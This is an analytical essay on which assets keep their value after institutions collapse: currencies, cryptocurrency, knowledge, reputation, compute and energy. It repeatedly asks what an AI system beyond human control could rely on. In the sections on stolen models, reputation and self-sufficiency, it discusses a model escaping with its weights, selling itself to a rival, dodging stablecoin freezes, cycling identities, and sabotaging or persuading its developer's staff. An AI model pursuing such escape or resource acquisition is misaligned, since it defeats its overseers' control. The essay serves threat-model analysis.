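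If a note buys 30 cents' worth of goods and costs 3 cents to print and deliver, a forger makes 27 cents on each. Every extra shipment lowers the value of notes, until a note is worth only what it costs to make and forgery is no longer profitable. The shilling stopped losing value at that point because the average Somali would accept only denominations issued before 1991, a habit Luther describes in an abstract published by George Mason University (2012). If people had also accepted a 100,000-shilling note, forgers could have printed one for about the same 3 cents, and the same process would have driven the shilling down to a hundredth of the value it settled at.

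By 2017, genuine and forged 1,000-shilling Somali notes were both worth about 4 cents, according to the finance blog Moneyness (2017). niepelt.ch's *Money without a Government* quotes a *Financial Times* report that up to 98% of the notes in circulation were fake. Shopkeepers had more or less stopped distinguishing forged notes from genuine ones, but the difference mattered again once a restored central bank planned to print new notes and had to decide what the forgeries were worth.

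A 1,000-shilling note kept 10% of its dollar value over 17 years, or about 6% after allowing for American inflation. This was a heavy loss, but far smaller than the one holders of marks suffered under a functioning German government. Cash also did much better than bank deposits, because the banks had closed. This may be the least encouraging feature of the case for an AI system, since one without a body could use physical cash only through helpers. Luther and White also accept that a state may be needed in practice to launch an unbacked currency. An AI could therefore go on using a collapsed state's money but might not be able to start its own.

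### Iraq's Swiss dinar

Iraq's "Swiss dinar" gained value after its issuer abandoned it. King (2004) describes this in *The Institutions of Monetary Policy*, a lecture he gave as governor of the Bank of England. Iraq had used high-quality notes, known as Swiss dinars because their printing plates came from Switzerland. After the 1991 Gulf War, sanctions cut off the supply, so Saddam Hussein's government printed lower-quality notes at home with his portrait on them. In May 1993 it announced that the old 25-dinar note would no longer be valid and gave people three weeks to exchange it.

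People in the Kurdish north, which was outside Saddam's control, had no chance to do so. They kept using the old notes, the Swiss dinars, which now had no government backing them and no central bank managing them. In the rest of Iraq, King reports, the government printed so much money that the cash in circulation rose from 22 billion to 584 billion dinars in four years. Nobody could print more Swiss dinars, and good forgeries were hard to make, so the supply could only shrink as notes wore out.

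King attributes the value of Swiss dinars largely to what people expected of future governments. Scarcity alone does not explain it, since many scarce pieces of paper are worthless. As an American invasion became more likely, the Swiss dinar rose from about 18 to the dollar in mid-2002 to about 6 in May 2003. The chance had grown that Saddam would fall and that a new government would honour the old money, and nothing about the notes or the northern economy could explain a threefold rise in less than a year.

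The bet on the Swiss dinar succeeded in 2003, when the occupying authorities introduced a new currency and gave 150 new dinars for each Swiss dinar and one for each Saddam dinar. Someone in Baghdad who exchanged a 25-dinar note in 1993 and kept the replacement would have received 25 new dinars, while someone in the north who missed the deadline and kept the old note would have received 3,750.

The shilling and the Swiss dinar both outlived their issuers, but for different reasons. Somalis only needed to believe that their neighbours would take a note the next day, and the cost of printing kept its value from falling further. The Swiss dinar depended more on a fixed supply and on the hope of a better government. Conversely, money loses value when people expect the next government to refuse it. Confederate dollars became worthless when the South lost the American Civil War in 1865, because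 the winners had no intention of redeeming them.

Iraq got a new currency, as Germany had in 1923, and Somalia eventually got a new central bank. People who kept old notes and deeds through these crises could reasonably hope that a later government would deal with their claims. If people expected institutions to end for good, or expected AI systems to replace them with arrangements that did not use human money, that hope would disappear and the notes could lose their value long before the final collapse.

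### What cryptocurrency needs

Cryptocurrency's designers meant it to work without a state, so it might seem to avoid most of these problems. Bitcoin, the oldest and largest, began in 2009 without a government launching it. Thousands of computers keep copies of a public ledger that records which coins belong to which address. To spend coins, the holder signs a message with a private key, a secret number that matches the address. Computers called miners compete to add batches of payments to the ledger and earn new coins when they succeed. The rules limit the total to 21 million coins.

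Keeping and sending bitcoin requires no bank account, passport or court, and no issuer can cancel the coins. A refugee can carry bitcoin across a border by memorising a list of words from which software can recreate the private key needed to spend it. An AI system could hold a key just as well, and this is probably the easiest way for a system without legal standing to control money directly.

The network still needs electricity, specialised chips and an internet connection, though not in any particular country. In 2021 China, where a large share of the miners were, banned mining, and the network's computing power fell by about half within two months. Bitcoin adjusts to such losses by resetting how hard it is to add to the ledger. It does this after every 2,016 batches (normally two weeks), based on the recent pace, to keep the average near one batch every ten minutes. If half the miners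 vanish overnight, batches take about twenty minutes until the next reset and then return to normal. Payments slowed down in 2021 but continued, and by the end of the year miners elsewhere had replaced the lost capacity. This is good evidence that the network can survive a rule change in one large country, but little evidence about whether it would survive a worldwide failure of power grids or the internet.

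Stolen bitcoins are harder to spend than to hold. In 2016 a thief took about 119,000 bitcoins from the exchange Bitfinex. Over the next five years, the thief and an accomplice moved only about 25,000 of them out of the original wallet, according to the US Justice Department. Every payment was visible on the public ledger, and exchanges, which swap coins for ordinary money, ask customers who they are. No court could have reversed the theft on the ledger itself, but in 2022 investigators found the private keys in an online storage account and used them to seize more than 94,000 coins, then worth about $3.6 billion.

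Bitcoin's value also depends entirely on acceptance, as the shilling's did. Between November 2021 and November 2022, bitcoin's price fell from about $69,000 to below $16,000 because demand weakened, even though no state had collapsed and the network still worked. Someone who had bought at the peak was left with less than a quarter of the value.

### How issuers freeze stablecoins

Stablecoins are supposed to avoid these swings. They are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money, usually one dollar each, and backs with bank deposits and government bonds. The two largest, Tether's USDT and Circle's USDC, move over public networks much as bitcoin does. But each issuer controls the program that records who holds its tokens, and can use it to blacklist addresses. Tokens at a blacklisted address stay visible, but the holder cannot move them. Tether can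 also destroy the frozen tokens and issue replacements to someone else, such as the victim of a theft.

Issuers use these powers. In August 2022 the United States sanctioned Tornado Cash, a service that hides where coins came from, and Circle promptly froze about $75,000 of USDC at the listed addresses. In March 2025 Tether froze about $28 million at Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, which then suspended its services. A 2025 US law requires issuers licensed under it to have the technical ability to block tokens when they receive a lawful order. A stablecoin can therefore be as vulnerable as a bank deposit for an excluded holder, and a freeze can take effect within minutes anywhere in the world.

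A stablecoin can also lose value when its issuer's bank gets into trouble. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, Circle, which issues USDC, had $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves there. USDC fell from $1 to about 88 cents over a weekend, a drop of about 12%, although its holders would have lost only about 8% if the whole deposit had vanished. The price recovered after the US government said it would protect all the bank's depositors.

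An AI system that wanted money outside the reach of governments would have to give up either a stable price or secure control. It could keep bitcoin as long as it kept the key secret, but the coins might lose most of their value in a bad year. Stablecoins would hold a steady price, but the issuer could freeze them if somebody linked the address to the AI and told the issuer.

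## Knowledge and reputation after political and economic upheaval

A government can freeze an account or seize a factory, but it cannot directly take people's knowledge or reputations. Families that have lost everything often conclude that education is the safest thing to own. Economists have tested this belief by studying landlords, refugees and scientists, and sociologists have studied what happens to traders' reputations when the market where they earned them disappears.

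### The grandchildren of China's landlords

Around 1950 the Chinese Communists redistributed roughly 40% of the country's farmland and gave each rural family a class label, which its children inherited. The children of "landlords" and "rich peasants" then faced discrimination in schooling and work, especially during the Cultural Revolution of 1966 to 1976. In *Persistence through Revolutions* (2020), Alberto Alesina and colleagues combined archival records with modern census and household survey data to study how these families fared. The revolutions at first largely closed the economic gap between the old elite and everyone else, as intended, but it later reopened. People whose grandparents had belonged to the elite earned 16% more than others and had over 11% more years of schooling.

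This doesn't show that the grandparents' knowledge explains the gap. Alesina and colleagues find that the grandchildren were also more likely to value education and to see hard work as critical to success, and that kinship networks had survived the revolutions. A family could pass on the habit of studying without passing on useful knowledge, and well-connected relatives could help someone who had neither. Inherited ability might also explain some of the gap.

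The recovery was also modest. Landlords had owned several times as much land as their neighbours, so a 16% income gap two generations later is a small remnant of the original advantage. The first generation fared far worse than the averages suggest, because many landlords were killed, and those who died childless had no grandchildren to survey.

An earlier Chinese upheaval followed a similar course. *People versus Places* (Shiue and Keller, 2025) finds that elite families kept their status after the Ming dynasty fell in 1644, although the regions that suffered the most destruction did badly for a long time. Families more exposed to the destruction seem to have turned towards the civil service, which men entered by passing examinations in the Confucian classics, and to have passed that ambition on more strongly. This worked because the new Qing dynasty soon restored the examinations. When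 it abolished them in 1905, scholars still knew the classics, but that knowledge lost most of its career value. Knowledge can therefore depend on an institution as much as a banknote does, if the institution is what makes it valuable.

### What displaced Poles chose to own

At the end of the Second World War, the Allies moved Poland's borders about 200 kilometres west. More than two million Poles had to leave Kresy, the eastern borderlands that became Soviet. Most resettled in western areas from which Germans had been expelled. Each family could bring up to two tons of belongings, including livestock.

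For *Forced Migration and Human Capital* (2020), Becker, Grosfeld and colleagues added questions about ancestry to a 2015 survey of almost 30,000 Poles. More than 11% had ancestors from Kresy. These descendants averaged 0.97 more years of schooling than other Poles, or 0.82 after adjusting for age, sex and where they lived. They were 11 percentage points more likely to have finished secondary school and 9 points more likely to have a degree. They also earned more and were less likely to be unemployed.

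The extra schooling came after people lost their property. In 1921, 57.6% of Roman Catholics in Kresy could read, compared with 63.9% in central Poland, and people from Kresy who were past school age when they moved had, if anything, slightly less education than other Poles. The advantage first appears among those who were children when they moved. The study is therefore evidence about what people choose to acquire after losing their property, not about how well existing knowledge survived.

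Other explanations fit the facts less well. Germans who fled to West Germany also had better-educated children, but mainly because local farmers already held the land and the newcomers had to find other work. Western Poland, by contrast, had plenty of empty farms. An older difference between east and west doesn't seem to be the cause either. In a second survey, of about 4,000 people in western Poland, Becker and colleagues traced where nearly 12,000 of the respondents' ancestors had lived in 1939. Among people living in the same municipality today, those whose ancestors came from just east of the new border had more schooling than those whose ancestors came from just west of it. The gap was still 0.94 years when the comparison included only ancestors from areas that could have ended up on either side, depending on which proposed border the Allies chose.

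Their explanation is that losing everything changed what people valued. Descendants of the displaced care less about material goods, own fewer of them than they could afford, and have higher hopes for their children's education. One peasant's memoir describes a new respect for "values that are indestructible, that cannot be lost".

Fear of another expulsion may have led settlers in the west to prefer education to property they could not take with them, but the results do not support it as the main cause. These settlers feared for decades that Germany would take the land back. If that fear were the main cause, the effect should be larger in the west than in central Poland, where nobody expected the border to move. The effect is 0.71 years in the west and 0.93 in central Poland, though the difference is within the margin of error and the comparison groups in the two regions are not the same.

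### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

The most direct comparison of knowledge with physical resources comes from German science. From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists who were Jewish or politically unwelcome, and during the war Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Neither shock had much to do with how good a department was, and they hit different departments to different degrees. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used this to estimate what each loss did to research in physics, chemistry and mathematics:

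| Loss to a department | Effect on output at first | Long-run effect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of its scientists | Down 0.2 standard deviations | The loss persisted |
| 10% of its buildings | Down 0.05 standard deviations | None |

(A standard deviation measures how much departments typically differ from one another.) Losing scientists initially did four times as much damage as losing buildings, and only the damage from losing scientists lasted. Losing the most eminent scientists was especially harmful. The two losses are equal as percentages but may not be equal in other ways, since a tenth of a department's buildings might have cost more or less to replace than a tenth of its staff. Physics also relies much more on expensive equipment now than it did in the 1930s, so a bombed laboratory might be harder to replace today.

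Waldinger shows that knowledge was a less secure resource than buildings for a department, because the department did not own what its professors knew. When they left, it lost their knowledge, and rebuilding money could not bring it back. The scientists who escaped kept their knowledge. Petra Moser and colleagues found in 2014 that American patenting rose by about 31% in the fields in which émigré chemists worked. That increase depended on American universities and firms being willing to employ them, and many dismissed scientists never reached safety.

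The war in Ukraine has had a smaller measured effect so far. *War and Science in Ukraine*, by Ganguli and Waldinger, finds that Ukrainian scientists published about 10% fewer papers after the Russian invasion, although 22% of the top universities suffered physical destruction. About 5% of the most prolific scientists were publishing with a foreign affiliation. Some of the decline came from power cuts that interrupted computers and experiments, and from difficulty travelling to work with colleagues, rather than from lost knowledge or buildings. Papers also take months or years to appear, so early figures probably understate the damage.

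### Reputation without courts

Knowledge can survive an upheaval in its holder's head alone, but reputation depends on other people. A reputation carries over only if people can still check that the person claiming it is the one who earned it, and if they still care about it.

The best-known historical case is the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Many of their letters survived in the storeroom of a Cairo synagogue. A merchant in Egypt who sent goods to Sicily needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could easily lie about the price and keep the difference. The economist Avner Greif argued in papers from 1989 and 1993 that the traders solved this problem mostly without courts. They shared news about one another's conduct, and if an agent cheated one member, none of the others would hire him until he had made amends.

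A simplified version of Greif's model shows why collective punishment matters. Suppose an agent earns *w* a year by staying honest, could steal *s* once, and would earn *u* a year from then on if he did. If *d* is the chance that the trade continues from one year to the next, honesty pays when

w/(1 − d) > s + d × u/(1 − d).

With *w* at 10, *s* at 50 and *d* at 0.9, honesty is worth 100. If only the victim refuses to hire the cheat, the cheat soon finds another employer and *u* might be 8, which makes cheating worth 122. If everyone refuses and the cheat has to take worse work, with *u* at 4, cheating is worth only 86.

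If an approaching upheaval raises the chance that the trade breaks up in a given year from 10% to 20%, then by the same calculation honesty is worth 50 and cheating 66, even with everyone ready to punish cheating. Concern for their reputation can therefore stop keeping people honest well before the group that maintains reputations disappears, and those who foresee this have a reason to stop trusting reputations.

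The Maghribis' history fits the idea that a reputation needs an audience. Their forebears left the area around Baghdad in the tenth century as it became less secure, and resettled in North Africa. According to Greif, their ties to one another survived the move. But when Egypt's rulers pushed them out of long-distance trade in the late twelfth century, the group dissolved into other Jewish communities.

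Historians dispute how far reputation alone kept the traders honest. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) reread the documents and argued that the traders took disputes to court, did business with outsiders, and left little evidence of collective boycotts. Greif replied in the same year that Edwards and Ogilvie had relied on a few misread documents and that the law played only a marginal part in controlling agents overseas. The surviving letters cannot settle how often the threat of a boycott kept someone honest, because they are incomplete and a successful threat left no boycott to record. Even if Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the traders plainly cared what others wrote about them. But reputation would then have worked alongside courts, making the case weaker evidence of what reputation could do after courts had gone.

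### Sellers who outlive their markets

Illegal drug markets on the dark web offer a cleaner test, because courts won't enforce drug sales. Buyers pay in cryptocurrency, usually without knowing the seller's real name, and then leave a rating. The Dutch crime research institute NSCR describes a study by Wojtek Przepiorka, Lukas Norbutas and Rense Corten (2017) in which better-rated sellers charged more and sold faster. Some later studies of such markets find that ratings have no effect on prices, and others find that ratings matter mainly to first-time buyers, who stop relying on them once they know a seller.

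These markets also close often, because the police shut them down or the operators vanish. Booij, Verburgh and colleagues estimate that a typical market lasts two years. Each closure wipes out the ratings stored there, like a small institutional collapse, and closures are frequent enough for researchers to compare what happens after them.

One comparison covers more than 7,500 seller accounts and 2.5 million buyer ratings over three years on the markets Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay. The search service Grams had linked accounts on different markets that belonged to the same seller. The sellers who kept their identity when they moved were mostly successful and highly rated, and their old record gave them an advantage over newcomers. Some of that advantage may have come from skill or reliable suppliers, which they would have had under any name. But sellers with good records made an effort to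 keep them, which they would have had little reason to do if buyers didn't care.

A well-known seller can lose their username when moving to a new market, because anyone can register it there first. Booij and colleagues explain that it is safer to publish a cryptographic key that matches a secret one, much as a bitcoin address does. An impostor can copy the public key onto a fake profile but cannot sign messages with the secret one, so buyers can check a seller's identity by asking for a signed message. This check does not rely on a market's records or a government's passports.

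Even so, sellers do not always want to be recognised. In 2017 the Dutch police secretly took over a market called Hansa and ran it for about a month, collecting data on its users, before closing it. When AlphaBay closed earlier, its sellers had mostly just moved to other markets. But among 220 sellers who registered on Dream Market, the largest surviving market, during and shortly after the Hansa operation, few of those from Hansa carried on as before. Some changed their username or key, and many started again with no history. A good record became a liability once sellers suspected that the police knew who they were.

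In lawful online work, reputation carries over in fewer cases. *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust* (Corten, Kas and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment on whether ratings from one crowd-work platform make people trust a worker on another. The results suggest that imported ratings may help only when the job is of the same type and the worker has no ratings yet on the new platform. For example, a translator's good ratings would help her little if she applied to do data entry. Imported ratings seem most useful for getting the first few customers.

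### A model's knowledge

An AI model's knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to determine how the model responds. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access can copy the file in hours, so confiscating one copy achieves little if others exist.

The ability to copy a model removes the main weakness in the human cases. A scientist's apprentices need years to learn even part of what she knows, and whatever only she knew is lost when she dies. Copying a model's weights copies all its abilities at once, including many that nobody could write down as instructions. Theft also has a different effect, because a company whose model escapes still has the model, unlike a German department that lost a physicist.

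However, running a model of that size takes a server with several specialised chips and a steady supply of electricity. An AI system that had saved its weights but lost its hardware would therefore be worse off than a refugee, who can still think while travelling. The weights would have no value until someone ran them again, and the system could do nothing to bring that about.

An AI model's knowledge also goes out of date. Its weights do not change after training unless someone trains them further, so a copy hidden for three years would have no information about those years until it could look it up, which is easy with an internet connection. The copy would also fall behind newer models, which is harder to fix and matters more if it competes with them. Models learn mainly from what people have recorded, so they may also lack tacit knowledge, such as the skills that chip factories depend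 on.

### How much is a stolen model worth?

In *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, a post based on interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, Xu argues that a model that escaped with nothing except its weights would already be rich. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do roughly whatever people can.) In the post's example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars training a model called Alice, which copies itself onto the internet. Alpha has between a hundred and a million times more resources than Alice, which makes it seem unlikely that Alice could catch up.

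Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million of her own. The employee has a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. She would need about 13 years to catch up if she doubled her capital relative to the fund's every year, or about 200 years if she earned 10% a year and the fund earned 5%. But she also knows the fund's trading strategies, which account for much of its value. Xu thinks that what she takes with her may be worth closer to a tenth of the fund's wealth, because she could sell the strategies to a rival. Alice's position is similar because she is Alpha's main product.

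The post then estimates what a rival company, Beta, would pay for her. It assumes that a monopoly on Alice is worth one to three times the training cost, that competition would halve the total profits, and that Beta would win between 10% and 50% of the market. Multiplying these gives

$1 trillion × ½ × 10% = $50 billion

at the low end and

$3 trillion × ½ × 50% = $750 billion

at the high end. Xu's own upper figure is $1.5 trillion, which seems to leave out one of the two halvings. Either sum would make Alice one of the richest actors in the world.

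Training cost is a reasonable guide to a model's value only if investors anticipate the technology. Xu quotes the researcher Paul Christiano's argument that if someone can raise a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world, it would have been worthwhile six months earlier to spend half as much on one that would merely transform it. Investors who understood this would bid up the price of chips and researchers until training a powerful model returned perhaps three times its cost, but not thirty. If they didn't understand it, a model might be worth far more than it cost to train, and there might be no buyer able to pay that much.

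One objection is that Beta's arrival might destroy most of the profits instead of the assumed half, because two sellers of the same software can keep undercutting each other until the price barely covers the cost of running it. Beta would then have little reason to pay a large sum. If Alice sold to several companies, each sale would also lower the value of the next.

Other critics think that comparing resources makes Alice look weaker than she is. What she owns may matter less than what she can do with other people's property. She might sabotage Alpha, steal from it or persuade its staff to act for her, and the copy of her still inside the company might quietly refuse to cooperate. This objection is a good reason not to treat a ratio of bank balances as a forecast. One critic cites Cortés and Pizarro, who conquered empires with a few hundred men, but they also relied on large numbers of local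 allies, so the example hardly shows that knowledge works without other people.

A less discussed problem is that a buyer will want to test the weights before paying billions for them, but once it has the weights, it no longer needs to pay. Companies normally solve this with contracts, but Alice cannot sue over the sale of stolen property. She could let Beta query her on a server she controls until the money arrives, but she would need such a server and a payment method that neither Beta nor a government could reverse. Xu concedes that legal action against pirated software and distrust of a runaway AI might reduce Beta's market share. These obstacles might also prevent the sale altogether.

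The weights' price depends on institutions far more than their usefulness does. The billions in the example are what a buyer willing to break the law would pay for the weights in a working market. If markets collapsed, that price would disappear, but Alice could still write software or design a machine as well as before on any computer she could still run on.

### Can an AI hold a reputation?

Whether Alice could get paid would depend partly on whether anyone trusted her. An AI system could sign its messages with a secret key, as drug sellers do. A person's signature is decent evidence that the signer is the same person with much the same character, because people rarely hand over their key and their character changes slowly. But an AI's signature shows only that the signer had the key, since the owner could retrain the model overnight to be dishonest and the new version would sign with the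 same key.

A fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any number in the file changes, would be a better sign of identity. Customers would still need hardware that can prove what it is running, or an inspector they trust, to be sure that their answers came from that file. They would also need to know about the model's instructions, since the same weights can behave very differently when given a new task.

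If all this could be checked, an AI's record might predict its conduct better than a person's does. A model with a million past customers has a longer history than any human professional, and an exact copy inherits its tendencies as well as its name. The drawback is that all the copies share one reputation, which any of them could ruin by cheating a customer. Suppose the reputation is worth *R* in future business, there are *n* copies, and one of them could gain *g* by cheating. A copy that cares about the group's total earnings cheats only if *g* is greater than *R*, but one that cares only about its own equal share cheats if *g* is greater than *R*/*n*. If the reputation is worth $10 million and there are a thousand copies, the first kind of copy cheats only for more than $10 million, while the second cheats for anything over $10,000. Customers would therefore want to know what the copies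 cared about, which is harder to check than a model's fingerprint.

A bad record might not follow an AI either. If new keys are easy to create, a system that has cheated can return under a new identity, as many of Hansa's sellers did. The usual defence is to distrust all newcomers until they have proved themselves, which also penalises honest ones. This defence works badly against a system that can open ten thousand accounts and behave well on all of them for a year.

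At present, most of the trust people place in an AI model is trust in the company behind it, which can be sued and has other products to sell. An escaped copy would lose that trust. It could try to claim a well-known model's good record by proving that their weights were identical, but the proof would also show everyone that it was stolen.

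## Compute, energy and infrastructure without their suppliers

A stolen model is useless without a computer to run it. A chip does the same calculations whatever the law says about its owner, so on the physical view, owning that computer should be safer than holding the money to rent one. But the chip also needs electricity, cooling and a replacement when it breaks, and the people who provide these things mostly do so because they are paid.

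### What a data centre needs by the hour, month and year

Electricity is the most urgent need, because servers stop almost at once without it. Data centres have batteries for the first few minutes of an outage and diesel generators after that, typically with enough fuel on site for a day or two. Cooling is nearly as urgent. One of Nvidia's recent cabinets holds 72 GPUs (the chips that do most AI work) and gives off about 120 kilowatts of heat, as much as 60 electric heaters. If the coolant stops flowing, the chips shut down within minutes. A data centre can keep calculating without a network connection, but it cannot serve customers or earn money.

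Data centre operators prepare well for short interruptions. Chan reports in *Iran's revenge* (2026) that Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, has spare water, power and telecom connections at its data centres. These backups work best when the disruption is local and brief, since generators need diesel deliveries to keep running.

Over weeks and months, parts break. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites Meta's training of Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per GPU, a cluster of 100,000 would be interrupted every half hour. *MCCL* (2026) gives a similar estimate for network links alone. If each link lasted five years (43,800 hours) on average, the first of 100,000 would fail after about 26 minutes. Real links may be much more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026)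 cites Alibaba figures in which only 0.057% of links fail each month, or about one every 13 hours among 100,000.

Software can handle many of these faults by restarting the job without the broken machine, but someone eventually has to replace the part. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of about 2,000 AI chips on which the share available for work rose from 86.3% to 98.3% in a few months, largely because of automatic fault detection and recovery. Repair times still depended mainly on when an outside company could service the chips. An AI system could probably run the software side of such a cluster today, but it would have more trouble getting the chips serviced.

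### How fast an unrepaired fleet shrinks

Suppose an AI system owns a large fleet of GPUs and can get no new ones. If a fraction *f* of them fails each year, the share still working after *t* years is

S(t) = (1 − f)^t.

Meta blamed roughly half of the Llama 3 interruptions on faulty GPUs or their memory, which works out at about nine faults a year for every 100 GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports a lower rate for a more recent job on about 32,000 GPUs. That job had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and faults in the GPUs' memory and processors caused just under a third of them. With the usual eight GPUs to a server, that is about 3.3 faults a year for every 100 GPUs. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites higher hardware failure rates of 2–5% a month at IBM, where many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. IBM's figure probably counts whole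 servers, which have many more parts that can break.

| Failure rate | Working after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% a year (recent 32,000-GPU job) | 97% | 85% | 71% |
| 9% a year (Llama 3) | 91% | 62% | 39% |
| 2% a month (low end of IBM's range) | 78% | 30% | 9% |

These rates are based on interruptions, some of which a restart fixes for good, so they may overstate how many chips fail permanently. But for any given rate of permanent failure, the table shows an upper bound on how much computing would still get done. It assumes that old chips fail no more often than new ones, although AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of a GPU at about five to seven years. It also counts a chip as working even if the building has lost its power, cooling or network.

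The table also counts chips individually, although large models need several at once. The model with a trillion weights described earlier takes up one terabyte. Eight of Nvidia's H200 chips have about 1.1 terabytes of memory between them, which is barely enough, so a server that loses one chip can no longer hold the model. At a 9% yearly failure rate, the chance that all eight chips still work is 0.91^8, or 47%, after one year and 2% after five. Building complete servers from the good chips in broken ones would bring the usable share back towards 62%, but this requires a technician or a capable robot.

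Spare chips would help more. Keeping 1,000 GPUs running for ten years at this failure rate would use up roughly 900 spares, or perhaps twice that if the chips also wore out after six years. A system with enough spares could therefore go a decade without new deliveries, if it could install the spares and keep everything around them working. Skilled maintenance could also slow the decline. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) says engineers on one cluster cut the daily hardware failure rate from 2% to 0.1% by tackling recurring faults. They also learned not to use previously failed machines for large jobs, because such machines tended to fail again even after repair.

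### Solar panels, gas and the grid

Energy sources differ greatly in how much upkeep they need. A data centre that draws 100 megawatts around the clock could get its power in any of these ways:

| Source | Fuel | Main upkeep | How quickly it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels and batteries | None | Cleaning; new inverters and batteries after 10 to 15 years | Gradually, apart from long spells of cloud |
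| Gas turbines on site | A constant supply by pipeline | Specialist inspections and parts every few years | Within minutes or hours of losing gas |
| Grid supply | Whatever its power stations burn | Operators, line crews and power station staff | Within seconds |

The grid is the easiest source of power to use because other people run it, but it also depends on the most people. Its operators have to match supply to demand every second. Gas turbines can generate power without the grid, but their gas supply may still depend on it. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, power cuts stopped some of the equipment that pumped gas to power stations, which made the electricity shortage worse.

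Solar panels come closest to the physical view's idea of a resource that works by itself. They typically lose about half a percent of their output a year, so after 25 years they would still produce about 88% of their original output. Most of the chips they were installed to power would probably have failed more than a decade earlier. But if panels average a quarter of their peak output, a 100-megawatt data centre needs 400 megawatts of them, covering around ten square kilometres, and at least 1,400 megawatt-hours of batteries to get through a 14-hour night. An AI system could not hide an installation that large or easily defend it, and it would need new inverters from a factory when the old ones failed.

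### Where new chips come from

Making a replacement GPU is much harder than making a replacement battery. Nvidia designs most AI chips but does not make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones. TSMC prints the smallest features with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML can build. These machines fire a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second to produce the light, then focus the light with mirrors that only the German firm Zeiss makes. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, supply nearly all the fast memory that sits beside the processor. The supply chain starts with very pure quartz, much of which comes from mines around one small town in North Carolina.

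If any of these firms shut down, production of advanced chips would fall sharply or stop, and rivals could not quickly take over. AI Impacts points out that much of the necessary knowledge exists only in the minds of engineers, who learned it through apprenticeship, and that other organisations have struggled to copy it. Seizing TSMC's buildings would therefore not be enough to produce chips.

### An oil company without its engineers

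Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, gives some idea of what happens to infrastructure that loses its skilled staff. In December 2002 much of its workforce joined a strike against President Hugo Chávez. His government broke the strike and dismissed about 18,000 employees, close to half of the total, including many engineers and managers. The state kept the wells, pipelines and refineries.

Before the strike, Venezuela produced about 3 million barrels of oil a day. Output fell to well under 1 million in January 2003, but recovered to about 2.5 million within months. Some of that oil came from projects that foreign companies ran with their own staff. Output stayed near 2.5 million for about a decade, then fell to around half a million by 2020.

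PDVSA lost nearly half its staff, and probably more than half its expertise, but kept about five-sixths of its output for years. The dismissals cannot explain all of the later collapse, because the government also spent too little on maintenance, the oil price fell in 2014, and American sanctions followed. But experienced engineers might have slowed the decline. As in the German departments Waldinger studied, the people who left took their knowledge with them. Some went to Colombia, where former PDVSA managers helped build up a company that became one of the country's largest producers.

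The case suggests that infrastructure can run on a reduced staff for a surprisingly long time while it deteriorates. It is weaker evidence about chip factories, which have much smaller margins for error than oil wells, and it provides no direct evidence about infrastructure that loses all its staff.

### When could AI do without people?

An AI system would escape all these dependences if machines could do the work themselves. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems, tries to define when this would be true in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026), a post from her newsletter Planned Obsolescence. Her test is whether AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. They would need chips, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. She thinks AI systems could pass this test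 within five years and more likely than not will within ten.

Cotra's definition concerns machines that are already in place. An AI system might have the skills to maintain a power station and still stop running after its owners died, because nobody had built enough robots to do the work. She expects the gap between having the skills and having the robots to be short, since AI companies and chipmakers will race to automate their own work.

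She also notes that the systems could grow for a while without new hardware by making their code more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. This could easily outweigh the decay shown in the table. If a system halved the computing its models needed every two years, a fleet that had shrunk to 62% of its original size after five years would be doing about 3.5 times as much work as at the start. Cotra expects such improvements to run out eventually, and the systems would still need electricity.

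The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks her forecast is far too early. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, he put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

Cotra and Lee agree that humanoid robots exist but are not yet very useful. Lee attributes this to their hardware. Dancing is fairly easy for a robot, but picking up an object without crushing it requires precise force, and no robot hand has a sense of touch close to a human's. Cotra thinks software is the greater problem, as she believes it was for self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could quickly make existing robot bodies useful. Faster progress in AI software therefore helps her case on this point, but it would not change Lee's mind about the rest of their disagreement,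 since he already accepts that AI may have the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

**Repair.** A person can work for decades, and a cut finger heals. Lee contrasts this with a prototype robot that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. The number of robots at work is roughly the number made each year multiplied by how many years each lasts. Keeping a million at work would take 100,000 new robots a year if each lasted ten years, but 52 million if each broke after a week and nobody could repair it.

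Lee supports his caution with the example of Starship, whose delivery robots seemed to work well on a university campus six years earlier but still have not spread everywhere. He suspects that repair costs and low profits held them back. This is good evidence about robots that compete with cheap human labour, but weaker evidence about an AI system trying to operate without people, because such a system might use robots that no business would buy. It would still have to get the factories built first, and until then it would probably depend on investors who cared about profit.

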